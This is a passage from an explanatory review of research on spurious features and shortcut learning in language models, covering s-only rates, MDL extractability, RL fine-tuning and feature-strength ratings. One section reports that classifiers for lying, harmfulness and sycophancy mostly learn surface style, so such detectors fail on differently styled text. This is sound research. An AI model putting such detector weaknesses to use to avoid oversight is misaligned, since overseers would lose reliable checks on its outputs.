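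The sentences in SMNLI are natural, but subsampling can balance only the features that someone has recorded. Fiction differs from government reports in vocabulary, sentence length and much else, so subsampling by genre changes these features too. Subsampling also needs enough examples of every combination of feature and label, and some combinations, such as full word overlap without entailment, are rare.

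### Frequency, purity and the s-only rate

Studies that insert markers usually report two numbers instead of an s-only rate. One is the share q of all texts that contain the marker. The other is the share π of those texts that have the label the marker goes with, which Eshuijs and colleagues call its purity. The two combine as

s-only rate = q(1 − π).

For the "!!" cue used by Joshi and colleagues, q is 0.25 and the purity π is 0.9, so the s-only rate is 0.25 × 0.1. This means 2.5 percent of all texts were counterexamples. The table uses the same formula for other datasets with a purity near 90 percent and for one actor's name with a purity of 80 percent.

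| Cue | Texts with the cue | Purity | s-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues' design, one setting | 52.5% | 90.5% | 5% |
| One genre in SMNLI, test set with ρ = 0.9 | 33.3% | 90% | 3.3% |
| "!!" added to MNLI | 25% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Full word overlap in MNLI | under 1% | 89% | under 0.1% |
| One actor's name in film reviews | 0.1% | 80% | 0.02% |

Cues that are about equally reliable can thus have s-only rates that differ by a factor of fifty or more. The absolute numbers also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues' training set has 24,862 reviews, so a name with a frequency of 0.1 percent appears in about 25 of them. At 80 percent purity, about five of those are counterexamples. Inserting the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

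Purity needs a comparison with the overall frequency of the label. In a second dataset, Lamb and colleagues had a language model work the word "Bayesian" into film reviews, mostly positive ones, and "pineapple" into mostly negative ones. If a share c of all reviews is positive, and the inserted word matches the label with probability ρ, then

P(positive | "Bayesian") = cρ / (cρ + (1 − c)(1 − ρ)).

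With c = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a coin toss decides which word goes into each review, yet 80 percent of the reviews with "Bayesian" are positive because 80 percent of all reviews are. The formula reduces to ρ when there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so Lamb and colleagues keep the labels balanced.

The datasets in the table also differ in their t-only texts. In Lovering and colleagues' design, every training text with the label 1 has the cue. In the film reviews, nearly all texts with either label lack the planted name, so a model that ignored names would do almost as well in training. The same s-only rate may therefore have different effects in the two kinds of dataset.

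### Extractability as description length

Lovering and colleagues began from two findings about BERT that seemed to conflict. After training on MNLI, the model predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. But a simple classifier can identify who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90 percent accuracy. The model could therefore detect a better feature than word overlap, but it did not use it, even though some MNLI pairs break the overlap rule.

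Their explanation is that a model can detect both features, but one is easier to detect than the other. Accuracy may not show this difference, since a classifier can learn to detect the word "dog" and to detect "dog" as the subject of "run" equally well but need very different amounts of training for each. They therefore measure extractability with the prequential minimum description length (MDL), a method that Voita and Titov introduced to the study of language models in 2020.

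Suppose that two people have the same texts, and one wants to tell the other which of them have a certain feature, using as few bits as possible. Both train the same model on the answers sent so far and use it to predict the next one. If the model gives the correct answer the probability p, sending that answer costs −log₂ p bits. An even guess costs 1 bit, a correct prediction made with 99 percent confidence costs about 0.015 bits, and a wrong one made with the same confidence costs 6.6. The description length is the sum of these costs:

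MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁).

Here yᵢ is 1 if text xᵢ has the feature and 0 otherwise, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model's parameters after training on the earlier examples. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes the same running sum and contrasts it with an older method that adds a penalty for model complexity.

For example, a model might learn two features from 1,000 texts. It guesses on the first 10 texts for one feature and on the first 500 for the other, and afterwards it gives the right label a probability of 0.99 in both cases. Encoding the labels takes about 24 bits for the first feature and 507 bits for the second, although the final accuracy is the same. On a plot of bits per label against the number of texts seen so far, the MDL is the area under the curve. A feature that the model learns quickly has a small area, so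 a low MDL means high extractability.

Retraining after every text would take too long, so Lovering and colleagues retrain after blocks of examples. The first block is 0.1 percent of the data, and later blocks roughly double in size. To obtain MDL(s), they train the model to tell s-only texts from neither texts, which have the same label and differ in s. For MDL(t) they use s-only and both texts, which differ in t. The ratio

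MDL(s) / MDL(t)

is the relative extractability of the target feature. It is above 1 if t is easier to detect than s, and close to 0 if t is much harder.

Joshi and colleagues trained a probe on a fixed representation, but Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's parameters change when they measured MDL. Their MDL therefore measures how easily a model can learn to detect a feature during fine-tuning, not only how clearly the pre-trained representation contains it.

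### Sequences of numbers

The first experiment trained a small recurrent network, with no pre-training, on sequences of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. Lovering and colleagues chose four target features of different difficulty. The table gives the description lengths in thousands of bits.

| Target feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
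|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two symbols are identical | 0.42 | 176 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring symbols are identical | 0.37 | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last symbols are identical | 0.37 | 398 | 0.001 |

Each training set had 200,000 sequences, at first half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of them with s-only sequences. They tested on 1,000 sequences from each of the four groups.

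When t was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors at an s-only rate of 0.1 percent, or 200 sequences out of 200,000. When t was a match between the first and last symbols, the network kept using the 2 even when a large part of the training data contradicted it. The other two target features fell in between. At every s-only rate, the network made more errors when t was harder to extract relative to the 2.

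Guessing each answer would take 200,000 bits in total, but two of the target features have an MDL above that. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting the small early blocks and then making confident but wrong predictions. The highest values are therefore only a rough guide to difficulty.

Lovering and colleagues also used the experiment to check how they measure MDL(t). Their usual method pairs texts that have only s with texts that have both features. Because number sequences can have t without s, the researchers could also try a more direct method, which pairs sequences that have only t with sequences that have neither. The two methods ranked the four features in the same order, but for the hardest one the direct method gave 607,000 bits instead of 398,000.

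### Twenty pairs of grammatical features

The second experiment used English sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. The target features came from three rules of grammar. The first is subject-verb agreement. The second is that words such as "ever" need a negation or a similar expression in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is acceptable, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The third is that some verbs need an object. "I know what you recognized" is acceptable because "what" is the object of "recognized", but "I know that you recognized" is unacceptable because the verb has no object.

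For each rule, Lovering and colleagues added spurious features such as sentence length, tense, the presence of certain words, or whether a noun was singular. Combining these with simpler and more complex versions of the templates gave 20 datasets. Each dataset started with 2,000 sentences, half with both the target and spurious features and half with neither. They used the same seven rates of sentences with only the spurious feature (s-only), where 0.1 percent is two sentences.

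They fine-tuned four pre-trained models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and trained a recurrent network on fixed GloVe word vectors. To measure how much counter-evidence each model needed on each dataset, they recorded the lowest s-only rate at which its F-score on the test set exceeded 0.99. They then compared this rate with the ratio of description lengths using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the rate always falls as the ratio rises and 0 if the rate tends neither to rise nor to fall.

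| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GloVe network | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

All five models needed more s-only sentences when t was harder to detect relative to s. When t was easier to detect than s, the pre-trained models often classified s-only sentences correctly without having seen any in training.

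In these tasks, the extractability of the spurious feature alone predicts how much counter-evidence RoBERTa and GPT-2 need almost as well as the ratio of the two features' extractability does. The extractability of the target feature alone predicts very little. T5 shows the opposite tendency.

With only twenty datasets, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.93 to −0.58 for BERT and −0.86 to −0.31 for T5, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the datasets share three grammatical rules and are not independent. The measure of evidence is also coarse, since it can take only seven values.

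T5 needed more s-only sentences than the other pre-trained models, but Lovering and colleagues warn against reading this as a weakness of T5 itself. They had trouble training T5 the usual way, so they attached a classification layer to it, even though its pre-training had taught it to answer in text. The GloVe network's result is also hard to interpret, because the network could learn the target feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

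As a further check, they replaced MDL with a related measure, the area under the curve of errors on held-out data. The correlation with the ratio remained between −0.56 and −0.81 for the four pre-trained models, but disappeared for the GloVe network.

### How far the explanation reaches

Lovering and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model may not use a good feature if pre-training has left it much harder to extract than a cue, even when the model can learn the feature in isolation. As a standard for pre-training, they suggest that a model represents a feature well enough if the feature is as easy to extract as the text's surface properties.

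They avoid calling the relationship causal. Testing causation would require changing the extractability of t while keeping everything else the same. They propose doing this by training the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, which might make grammatical features easier to extract, before training it on the biased data. If extractability is the cause, the model should then need fewer s-only sentences.

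The correlation is also partly to be expected, because MDL(t) is measured on a task similar to the one it predicts. To measure it, Lovering and colleagues train the model to distinguish sentences containing both features from s-only sentences. A model whose biased training set includes s-only sentences has to learn the same distinction. Measuring MDL(t) on frozen representations would have been a stricter test of the idea that pre-training determines which features a model will use.

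However, they measure extractability on separate data, where s is not correlated with the label. This separates extractability from the evidence in the training set, which is harder to do when the measure comes from a model trained on the biased data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the "availability" of a shortcut while varying how well it predicted the correct label, and found that availability rose with the correlation. High availability could therefore mean that the shortcut is easy to detect, that it is a good predictor, or both.

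The experiments are also limited to one spurious and one target feature at a time. Real datasets contain many cues, and s-only texts for one cue need not be counterexamples for the others. The same 2026 work found a related problem in bird photographs, where its measure could not detect a shortcut that the network learned after another.

The English tests also lack sentences with t but not s, so a model that passes them may still use the rule "t and s together". Some templates cannot produce such sentences. For example, if s is "contains a negation word" and "ever" is acceptable only after a negation, then t never occurs without s.

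Raising the s-only rate also changes the balance of labels. Each added s-only text replaces one of the others, so at a rate of 50 percent only a quarter of the training texts have the label 1. A model that always answered 0 would then be right on 75 percent of the training data and would make no s-only errors. A high error on "both" texts reveals such a model. In the English experiments that error stayed low for the pre-trained models, so this explanation does not apply to them, but it matters in the next experiment.

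### The same design with reinforcement learning

Chatbots usually go through a further stage of training, which scores the model's responses and adjusts its parameters to raise the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the findings of Lovering and colleagues also hold for this kind of training. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews to continue.

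In reinforcement learning a text has no correct label that could define t. Cruz and colleagues therefore define the target feature through the score, or reward. A feature t of the prompt is a target feature if it decides which of two reward functions applies. In their main experiment the reward for continuing prompt x with text y was

R(x, y) = M(x + y) if t(x) = 1, and −M(x + y) if t(x) = 0.

M is the output of a sentiment classifier, which is higher for more positive text. The model therefore earned a high reward by writing positive text after prompts with t and negative text after prompts without it. A spurious feature correlates with t in the training prompts but has no effect on the reward.

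Each feature was a change to the start of the prompt. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of 10. A high rating was the target feature (t), and the word "review" after the rating was the spurious feature (s). In another task, t was an even number of spaces among the first 11 tokens, which was meant to be practically impossible for the model to detect. The table lists all six tasks, with the s-only rate at which the model began to earn a high reward on s-only prompts.

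| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | s-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Starts with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "film", not "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$", placed after any "#" | "#" | 1.33 | none |
| "$", placed before any "#" | "#" | 1.58 | none |
| Starts with "-" | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

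The order matches what the earlier work would predict, but the evidence for it is weaker because only three of the tasks required any s-only prompts. The ratios for the rating and the "film" task are also close, at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 over repeated measurements.

These prompts can have t without s, unlike the English sentences of Lovering and colleagues, so Cruz and colleagues could test t-only prompts. In the rating task, more s-only prompts in training led to higher rewards on t-only prompts, as one would expect if the model had stopped using the word "review". When t was a "-" at the start, the model did well on t-only prompts even with no s-only prompts in training. In most of the other tasks, adding s-only prompts did not teach the model what to do when t occurred alone.

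Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response for each of the three kinds of prompt it had seen, and that nothing it learned carried over to the fourth. The rule "t and s together" would produce the same failure. They also point out that the two features occupy fixed places in the rating task's prompt, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

The task with the even number of spaces shows that a good result on s-only prompts can be misleading. The model first earned a high reward on these prompts at the rate of 50 percent, but its reward on prompts with both s and t fell sharply at that rate. Cruz and colleagues think that it had learned to write negative text after every prompt. Because t is so hard to detect and present in only a quarter of the training prompts, this strategy works fairly well, but a model that follows it has not learned to use t.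 The 50 percent in the table is therefore better read as a failure to learn the task than as the amount of evidence the task requires.

The analysis excludes runs in which the model did not earn a high reward on either prompt, because training had not produced a good policy. This is reasonable for studying what successful models learn, but the results do not describe what reinforcement learning does on average.

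Similar patterns appeared with a larger version of GPT-2 and in a task that used toxicity instead of sentiment. Cruz and colleagues also repeated the number experiment with a small transformer. Given ten digits, it had to continue with a rising sequence if t was present and a falling one if not. When t was as easy to detect as s, the model reached more than 90 percent of the maximum reward at an s-only rate of 10 percent. When t was a match between the first and last digits, the model did not reach a high reward on s-only or t-only prompts at that rate. The supervised network of Lovering and colleagues needed an s-only rate of only 0.1 percent for its easiest feature, but the two experiments used different networks and vocabularies, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason for the difference.

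### Larger and more recent models

BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all date from 2018 or 2019, and the largest model in these experiments is very small by current standards. Experiments from 2025 use models with billions of parameters and can show whether such models still pick up planted cues. However, they vary how common or reliable a cue is but not how hard the target feature is to extract, so they do not test the role of relative extractability.

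Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted a single token, such as a date or an HTML tag, into texts of one class only. They fine-tuned five models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In one experiment, they inserted one date into every training text of class 0. When they also put a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 of them to class 0, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without the dates. When they added the dates to the class 1 training texts instead, the model assigned 24,488 test texts to class 1.

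The models also relied on the token when only a quarter or half of the training texts in the class contained it. The remaining texts in that class were t-only, so they ruled out "follow s" but not "t or s". The token never appeared in the other class, so the s-only rate was zero and the rule "t or s" made no errors in training.

Training more parameters did not have a consistent effect. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that, on the smallest model, a higher LoRA rank (larger added matrices) increased reliance on a single inserted token. When the inserted tokens made up 10 percent of each affected text, a higher rank generally reduced reliance on them. The researchers report that neither larger models nor longer training eliminated this reliance.

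Counterexamples do not always make a model give up a cue either. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested COCONUT, a method that trains a language model to reason in internal vectors instead of words. Option C was correct in 75 percent of the multiple-choice training questions, so the other quarter contradicted the cue. After training, about 70 percent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 percent for the original model. Its accuracy on validation questions was only slightly lower than after training on balanced data.

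The small loss in accuracy suggests that the model used the cue mainly when it could not otherwise find the answer. Guessing C is sensible in such data because it is right three times out of four. This may also explain why GPT-2 still relied partly on actors' names at 80 percent purity, since it classified only 77 percent of unaltered reviews correctly even when the planted names were perfectly reliable in training. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, s does not help a model that detects t. When t is hard to detect, an imperfect cue remains useful, and a moderate number of counterexamples does not make dropping it worthwhile.

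Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on SMNLI training pairs with ρ = 1/3, where genre does not help predict the label. Its accuracy averaged 89.0 percent over the four test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points between them, so it hardly mattered whether genre and label agreed, as expected of a model that ignores genre. Because the experiment used only this one training value, it cannot show how strong the association must be before a model relies on genre.

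They mainly wanted a model that can use either feature on request. They added instructions that named a feature, such as "Base your judgment exclusively on ...". If the instruction named the genre, the training answer was the label tied to that genre. Otherwise it was the correct NLI label. The models followed both kinds of instruction with high accuracy. On pairs from three genres not seen in training, they gave the correct NLI label more than 80 percent of the time when told to focus on it. For such a model, the s-only error depends on the instruction as well as the training data.

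Results for models that generate longer answers are less regular. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on mathematics, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. They planted a pattern in 10 or 90 percent of the training examples, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from pairs or sets of good and bad answers.

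Accuracy often fell when the share of training examples with the planted pattern rose from 10 to 90 percent, most clearly when the right response to all of those examples was "no answer". In other settings it barely changed, and in one mathematics task it sometimes rose with ordinary fine-tuning. DPO and KTO did better on mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions. Shuieh and colleagues varied how common the cue was rather than how often it failed, so these shares are not s-only rates. The remaining examples were ordinary ones without the pattern, and none paired it with a wrong answer.

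## Controlled training: which of two coinciding features a model follows

When researchers vary the s-only rate, most of their training sets contain some texts that contradict the cue. In another design, two features coincide in every training example, like shape and location in the pictures of stars and moons, and the researchers then test the model on texts that have only one of the two. Si and colleagues call such training data underspecified. The labels fit both features equally well, so which feature the model follows must depend on its pre-training, its architecture or the way it learns.

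### Ambiguous tasks for RoBERTa

Warstadt and colleagues built 20 tasks of this kind by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in the "ing" form, as it is in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". The surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". Every training sentence has both features or neither, and every test sentence has exactly one. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature on the test sentences. It is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

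To test whether pre-training only teaches a model to detect linguistic features or also makes it more likely to use them, researchers pre-trained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base model, which was trained on about 30 billion words. In control tasks where only one feature predicted the label, most of the models learned the linguistic features well, although those trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four. When a surface feature predicted the label equally well, all the models except RoBERTa-base mostly followed the surface feature. RoBERTa-base tended to follow the linguistic feature, but still followed the surface feature much of the time.

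A small number of training sentences in which the two features did not coincide could change which one a model followed. The models pre-trained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature when such sentences made up between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the training data. Those pre-trained on 10 or 100 million words switched at between 0.3 and 1 percent, and those pre-trained on 1 million never switched completely. Pre-training therefore seems to keep changing which features a model uses long after the model can detect them.

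Among the surface features, most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured title case over the linguistic features.

### Underspecified prompts for GPT-3

Si and colleagues also tested which feature prompted models follow, giving them 16 labelled examples in each prompt. They used two versions of GPT-3: davinci, the original model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Both versions mostly labelled reviews by sentiment and ignored features such as length or the final punctuation mark. But on NLI and yes-or-no questions about a passage, davinci tended to follow surface features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 followed the dataset's standard label.

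Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the feature they tended to ignore. The table gives the share of answers that followed this alternative feature, averaged over tasks and features.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
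| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced by ones on which the features disagree | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, eight of the 16 examples are counterexamples, so only the intended feature fits all the labels, yet text-davinci-002 followed it in barely half of its answers. Explanations worked better, even though the examples they accompanied fitted both features. Si and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may partly be recognising a familiar task instead of learning the link between texts and labels from the examples.

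The averages combine features with very different results. On NLI, descriptive label words raised the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed the genre (government or fiction) from 28.7 to 95.5 percent, but lowered the share that followed word overlap from 39.2 to 36.0 percent.

### Thirty-seven features in 1,326 contests

Both experiments compare a small set of linguistic or standard features with a small set of alternatives. The 2026 feature-strength study compares every feature with almost every other, and tests whether one number per feature can predict the outcomes. A human author designed its experiments, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped run them.

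The study's opening example is a classifier meant to distinguish computer code from prose. If all the code in the training data contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English, the classifier could learn to recognise the language instead. The test texts are therefore Spanish prose and code with English text. A language model fine-tuned on the training data classified the test texts by language.

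Some of the 37 features are marks that a program can insert, such as a random string or a fixed closing sentence. Others concern style and structure, such as formal language or whether a passage tells a story. Others concern content, such as whether a passage asserts something false (lying), gives harmful advice, or goes along with a user's mistaken claim (sycophancy). The features form 666 pairs, and the study could produce texts with all four combinations of values for 663 of them. It tested each of these 663 pairs twice, once for each way the two features can coincide, for a total of 1,326 contests. For language and code, the training texts are Spanish code and English prose in one test, and English code and Spanish prose in the other.

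The study built its texts from a pool of short topics, such as how diet influences mood. Both classes used the same topics, so the topic could not reveal the class. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a passage on each topic with the required values of both features, and a program added the inserted marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each feature separately to check that the passage belonged in its group. The study matched the lengths of the test passages but not those of the training passages, so length could have served as a third cue during training. This does not seem to have mattered much, because length predicted the winner in only 53 percent of contests.

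The study mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and turned it into a classifier in two ways. The first was to fine-tune the model on passages, each followed by a question asking whether the passage belonged to category X or Y. The second was a linear probe, for which the study left the model unchanged, averaged its activations (the numbers it computes internally) over all the tokens of a passage, and trained a linear classifier on these averages.

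### A rating for features

On each test passage the two features point to different answers. If the classifier gives the answer that fits feature A the probability p, the log-odds in favour of A are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. The study averages them over the two groups of test passages and calls the result the feature difference, D(A, B). It then looks for a strength r for each feature such that

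D(A, B) ≈ r_A − r_B

for all pairs at once, using least squares. Chess players have a similar system in Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game.

For example, suppose A has a strength of 5 and B a strength of 3. The difference is 2, so the predicted odds that the classifier follows A are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 7.4/8.4, or 88 percent. If a third feature C has a strength of 2, the predicted odds for A against C are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. Adding the same constant to all three strengths would not change these predictions. The odds are a kind of average over the two test groups, since log-odds of 3 in one group and 1 in the other also give a difference of 2.

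To test the rating, the study left out one pair at a time, computed the strengths from the others, and predicted the missing result. The R² for the predicted feature difference was 0.74 with fine-tuning and 0.85 with probing. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with probing. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4 percent of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7 percent with probing.

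These are strong results for a model with one number per feature, but they cover only new pairings of features that had already been tested in many other pairings. Rating a new feature still requires training classifiers on it.

### Strong and weak features

Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Both change nearly every word of a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data were emotional passages with false claims and neutral passages with true ones. Every sentence in one neutral test passage was false, including the claim that engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The fine-tuned classifier put this passage in the class of neutral, true passages with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1.

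A lie detector trained on lies that share a style is therefore likely to detect the style. The weakness is probably partly due to model size, because a small model may lack the information needed to identify a false claim. In the study's fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features were stronger, most clearly harmfulness, but the others were still fairly weak.

Fine-tuning and probing did not rank the features in the same way. The rank correlation between the two was 0.63. For the probe, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that feature A shifts the average activations by a vector **a** when it is present and by −**a** when it is absent, and that B does the same with a vector **b**. The two training classes are then centred on **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**. A simple probe scores a passage by its position along the line between these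 centres. A passage that has A but not B lies at **a** − **b**, so its score is proportional to

(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

If A shifts the activations further than B does, the score is positive and the probe follows A. The score is also a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, as the rating assumes. The calculation is approximate because features do not add exactly and a trained probe may not lie exactly along this line, but the measured shifts predicted the probe strengths well.

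They predicted the fine-tuning strengths much less well. Inserted marks, for example, influenced a fine-tuned classifier far more than their small effect on the average activations would suggest. Fine-tuning may train the model to detect a mark that occurs at a single point in the text, but the study could not establish the cause.

The probe ranking was nearly the same across models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rankings from four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, had rank correlations of at least 0.98 with the Qwen3-1.7B ranking. Fine-tuning rankings varied more between models, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92.

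### Naming the intended feature

When two features coincide in the training data, the prompt can specify which one to use. The study added an instruction to classify passages by one named feature and ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this moved the classifier towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had previously favoured the other feature. Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, became slightly weaker when named, perhaps because they had little room to gain. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the instruction worked even when the named feature was lying.

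Naming had almost no effect on the probe that averages over the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have changed how the model represented it. The instruction seems to change the model's answer without much changing its representation of the text.

### Reversed pairs and near ties

The rating predicts that the model will follow the same feature whichever way the two are paired, because r_A − r_B does not depend on the pairing. The probe calculation gives the same prediction. In the reversed data, the classes are centred on **a** − **b** and −**a** + **b**, so a passage with both features scores (**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**), which is again |**a**|² − |**b**|².

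Fine-tuned classifiers did not always behave this way. They learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversal also changed which feature they learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses. In most of these cases, the two features had overlapping effects on the activations, but other overlapping pairs showed no large difference. The study found no conclusive explanation.

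When the two features had similar strength, about 40 percent of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to almost every passage. This answer agrees with A in one test group and with B in the other, so the log-odds cancel and the feature difference is close to zero. A difference near zero can therefore mean that the classifier uses both features or neither. Repeating the training on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned.

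### The author's doubts

The author checked the work mainly by reading the experiment write-ups and did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80 percent chance of being right.

The author's main worry is that the ratings depend on how the passages were made. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided how pronounced each feature would be, so a feature may seem weak because the passages expressed it faintly. The study tested this by making the losing features more intense, for instance by turning every sentence into a lie. This moved the fine-tuned classifiers towards the losing feature by an average of 3.7 on the log-odds scale, enough to reverse 58 percent of near ties, but most clear wins remained. The order of features with similar strengths is therefore uncertain, but the gap between, say, language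 and lying is too large for faint expression to explain.

### Predictivity and availability

The ratings show which features models follow, but not why. Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties that could matter, predictivity and availability. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it indicates the right label. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input and use it, which is close to what Lovering and colleagues call extractability. Two features that coincide perfectly are equally predictive, so a difference in availability would have to determine which one the model follows.

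To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues created artificial data. Each example has two hidden numbers, z_c for a core feature and z_s for a shortcut, and the sign of each number indicates the label with a chosen probability. The model sees neither number. It receives a list of 100 values,

x = α_c **w**_c z_c + α_s **w**_s z_s,

where **w**_c and **w**_s are random directions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut's contribution to the input larger, and so more available, but leaves its predictivity unchanged.

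Because both features are imperfect, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would. When both features predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time, networks relied too much on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied mainly on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature.

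Linear networks showed little of this bias. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and it was stronger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues also showed mathematically, for a simplified two-layer network, that the bias is absent in the linear case and present in a common nonlinear one.

This appears to conflict with the feature-strength study, in which linear probes strongly favoured some features. But Hermann and colleagues' data contain many examples on which the two features disagree, and a linear model can use them to learn how much weight to give each feature. When the features always coincide, no example provides this information, so the weights depend on how much each feature changes the input. The probes' inputs were also the activations of a large nonlinear network, which may already make some features more available than others.

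Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The classifier relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. This may help explain why models classify photographs by their backgrounds. Text features that affect a whole passage, such as leetspeak, have a similar advantage.

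### Parity functions of different complexity

A feature can also be less available because it is harder to compute. Researchers often study this with parity functions, which return 1 if certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. Changing any one of these positions changes the answer, so knowing only some of them gives no information about it. The more positions a parity function uses, the harder it is for a neural network to learn.

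Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained a small network on strings in which some positions determined a core feature and others a simpler, spurious one. The label always followed the core feature, and the spurious feature matched the label in a fraction λ of the examples. With λ = 0.9, the spurious feature and the label disagree in one example in ten. Half of these examples are s-only, so the s-only rate is 5 percent.

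Because the training data are enough to identify the core feature, the experiments measure how long the network takes to learn it. A simpler spurious feature delayed this learning more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. With unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature even at a correlation strength of λ = 0.99. With limited data, slow learning led to worse performance.

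Qiu and colleagues also found that some units in the network responded mainly to the positions of the spurious feature, while others came to respond to those of the core feature. The units that responded to the spurious feature largely kept their weights after the network had learned the core feature. A network that classifies s-only examples correctly can therefore still contain a working detector for the spurious feature. This would explain why retraining only the final layer on balanced data often reduces reliance on a spurious feature, since the final layer can give those units less weight.

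Several methods for removing cues assume that a network learns the cue before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found an exception with "staircase" functions, in which learning a simple part of the function helps with the next part. The network learned the core and spurious features of these functions at the same time. In such cases, methods that use early mistakes to find counterexamples can fail completely.

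Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parity features to compare a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network of fully connected layers. Each feature was a parity function of about half the bits in a d-bit string. A larger d made a feature less available, and random errors made it less predictive. The transformer handled errors better than the MLP did, but handled long strings worse. So the order of availability may differ between networks.

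In one experiment, five weak features each predicted the label correctly 60 percent of the time, and a sixth was always correct but harder to compute. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is correct about 68 percent of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both the MLP and the transformer had trouble learning the perfect feature once it was 10 bits long, except when the weak features had only two bits each. When every training example was new, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse.

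The comparison does not isolate the effect of design, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and the two networks had different training settings. Paren presents it as a way to bring out differences, not as a test of which design is better.

### Compression and the amount of data

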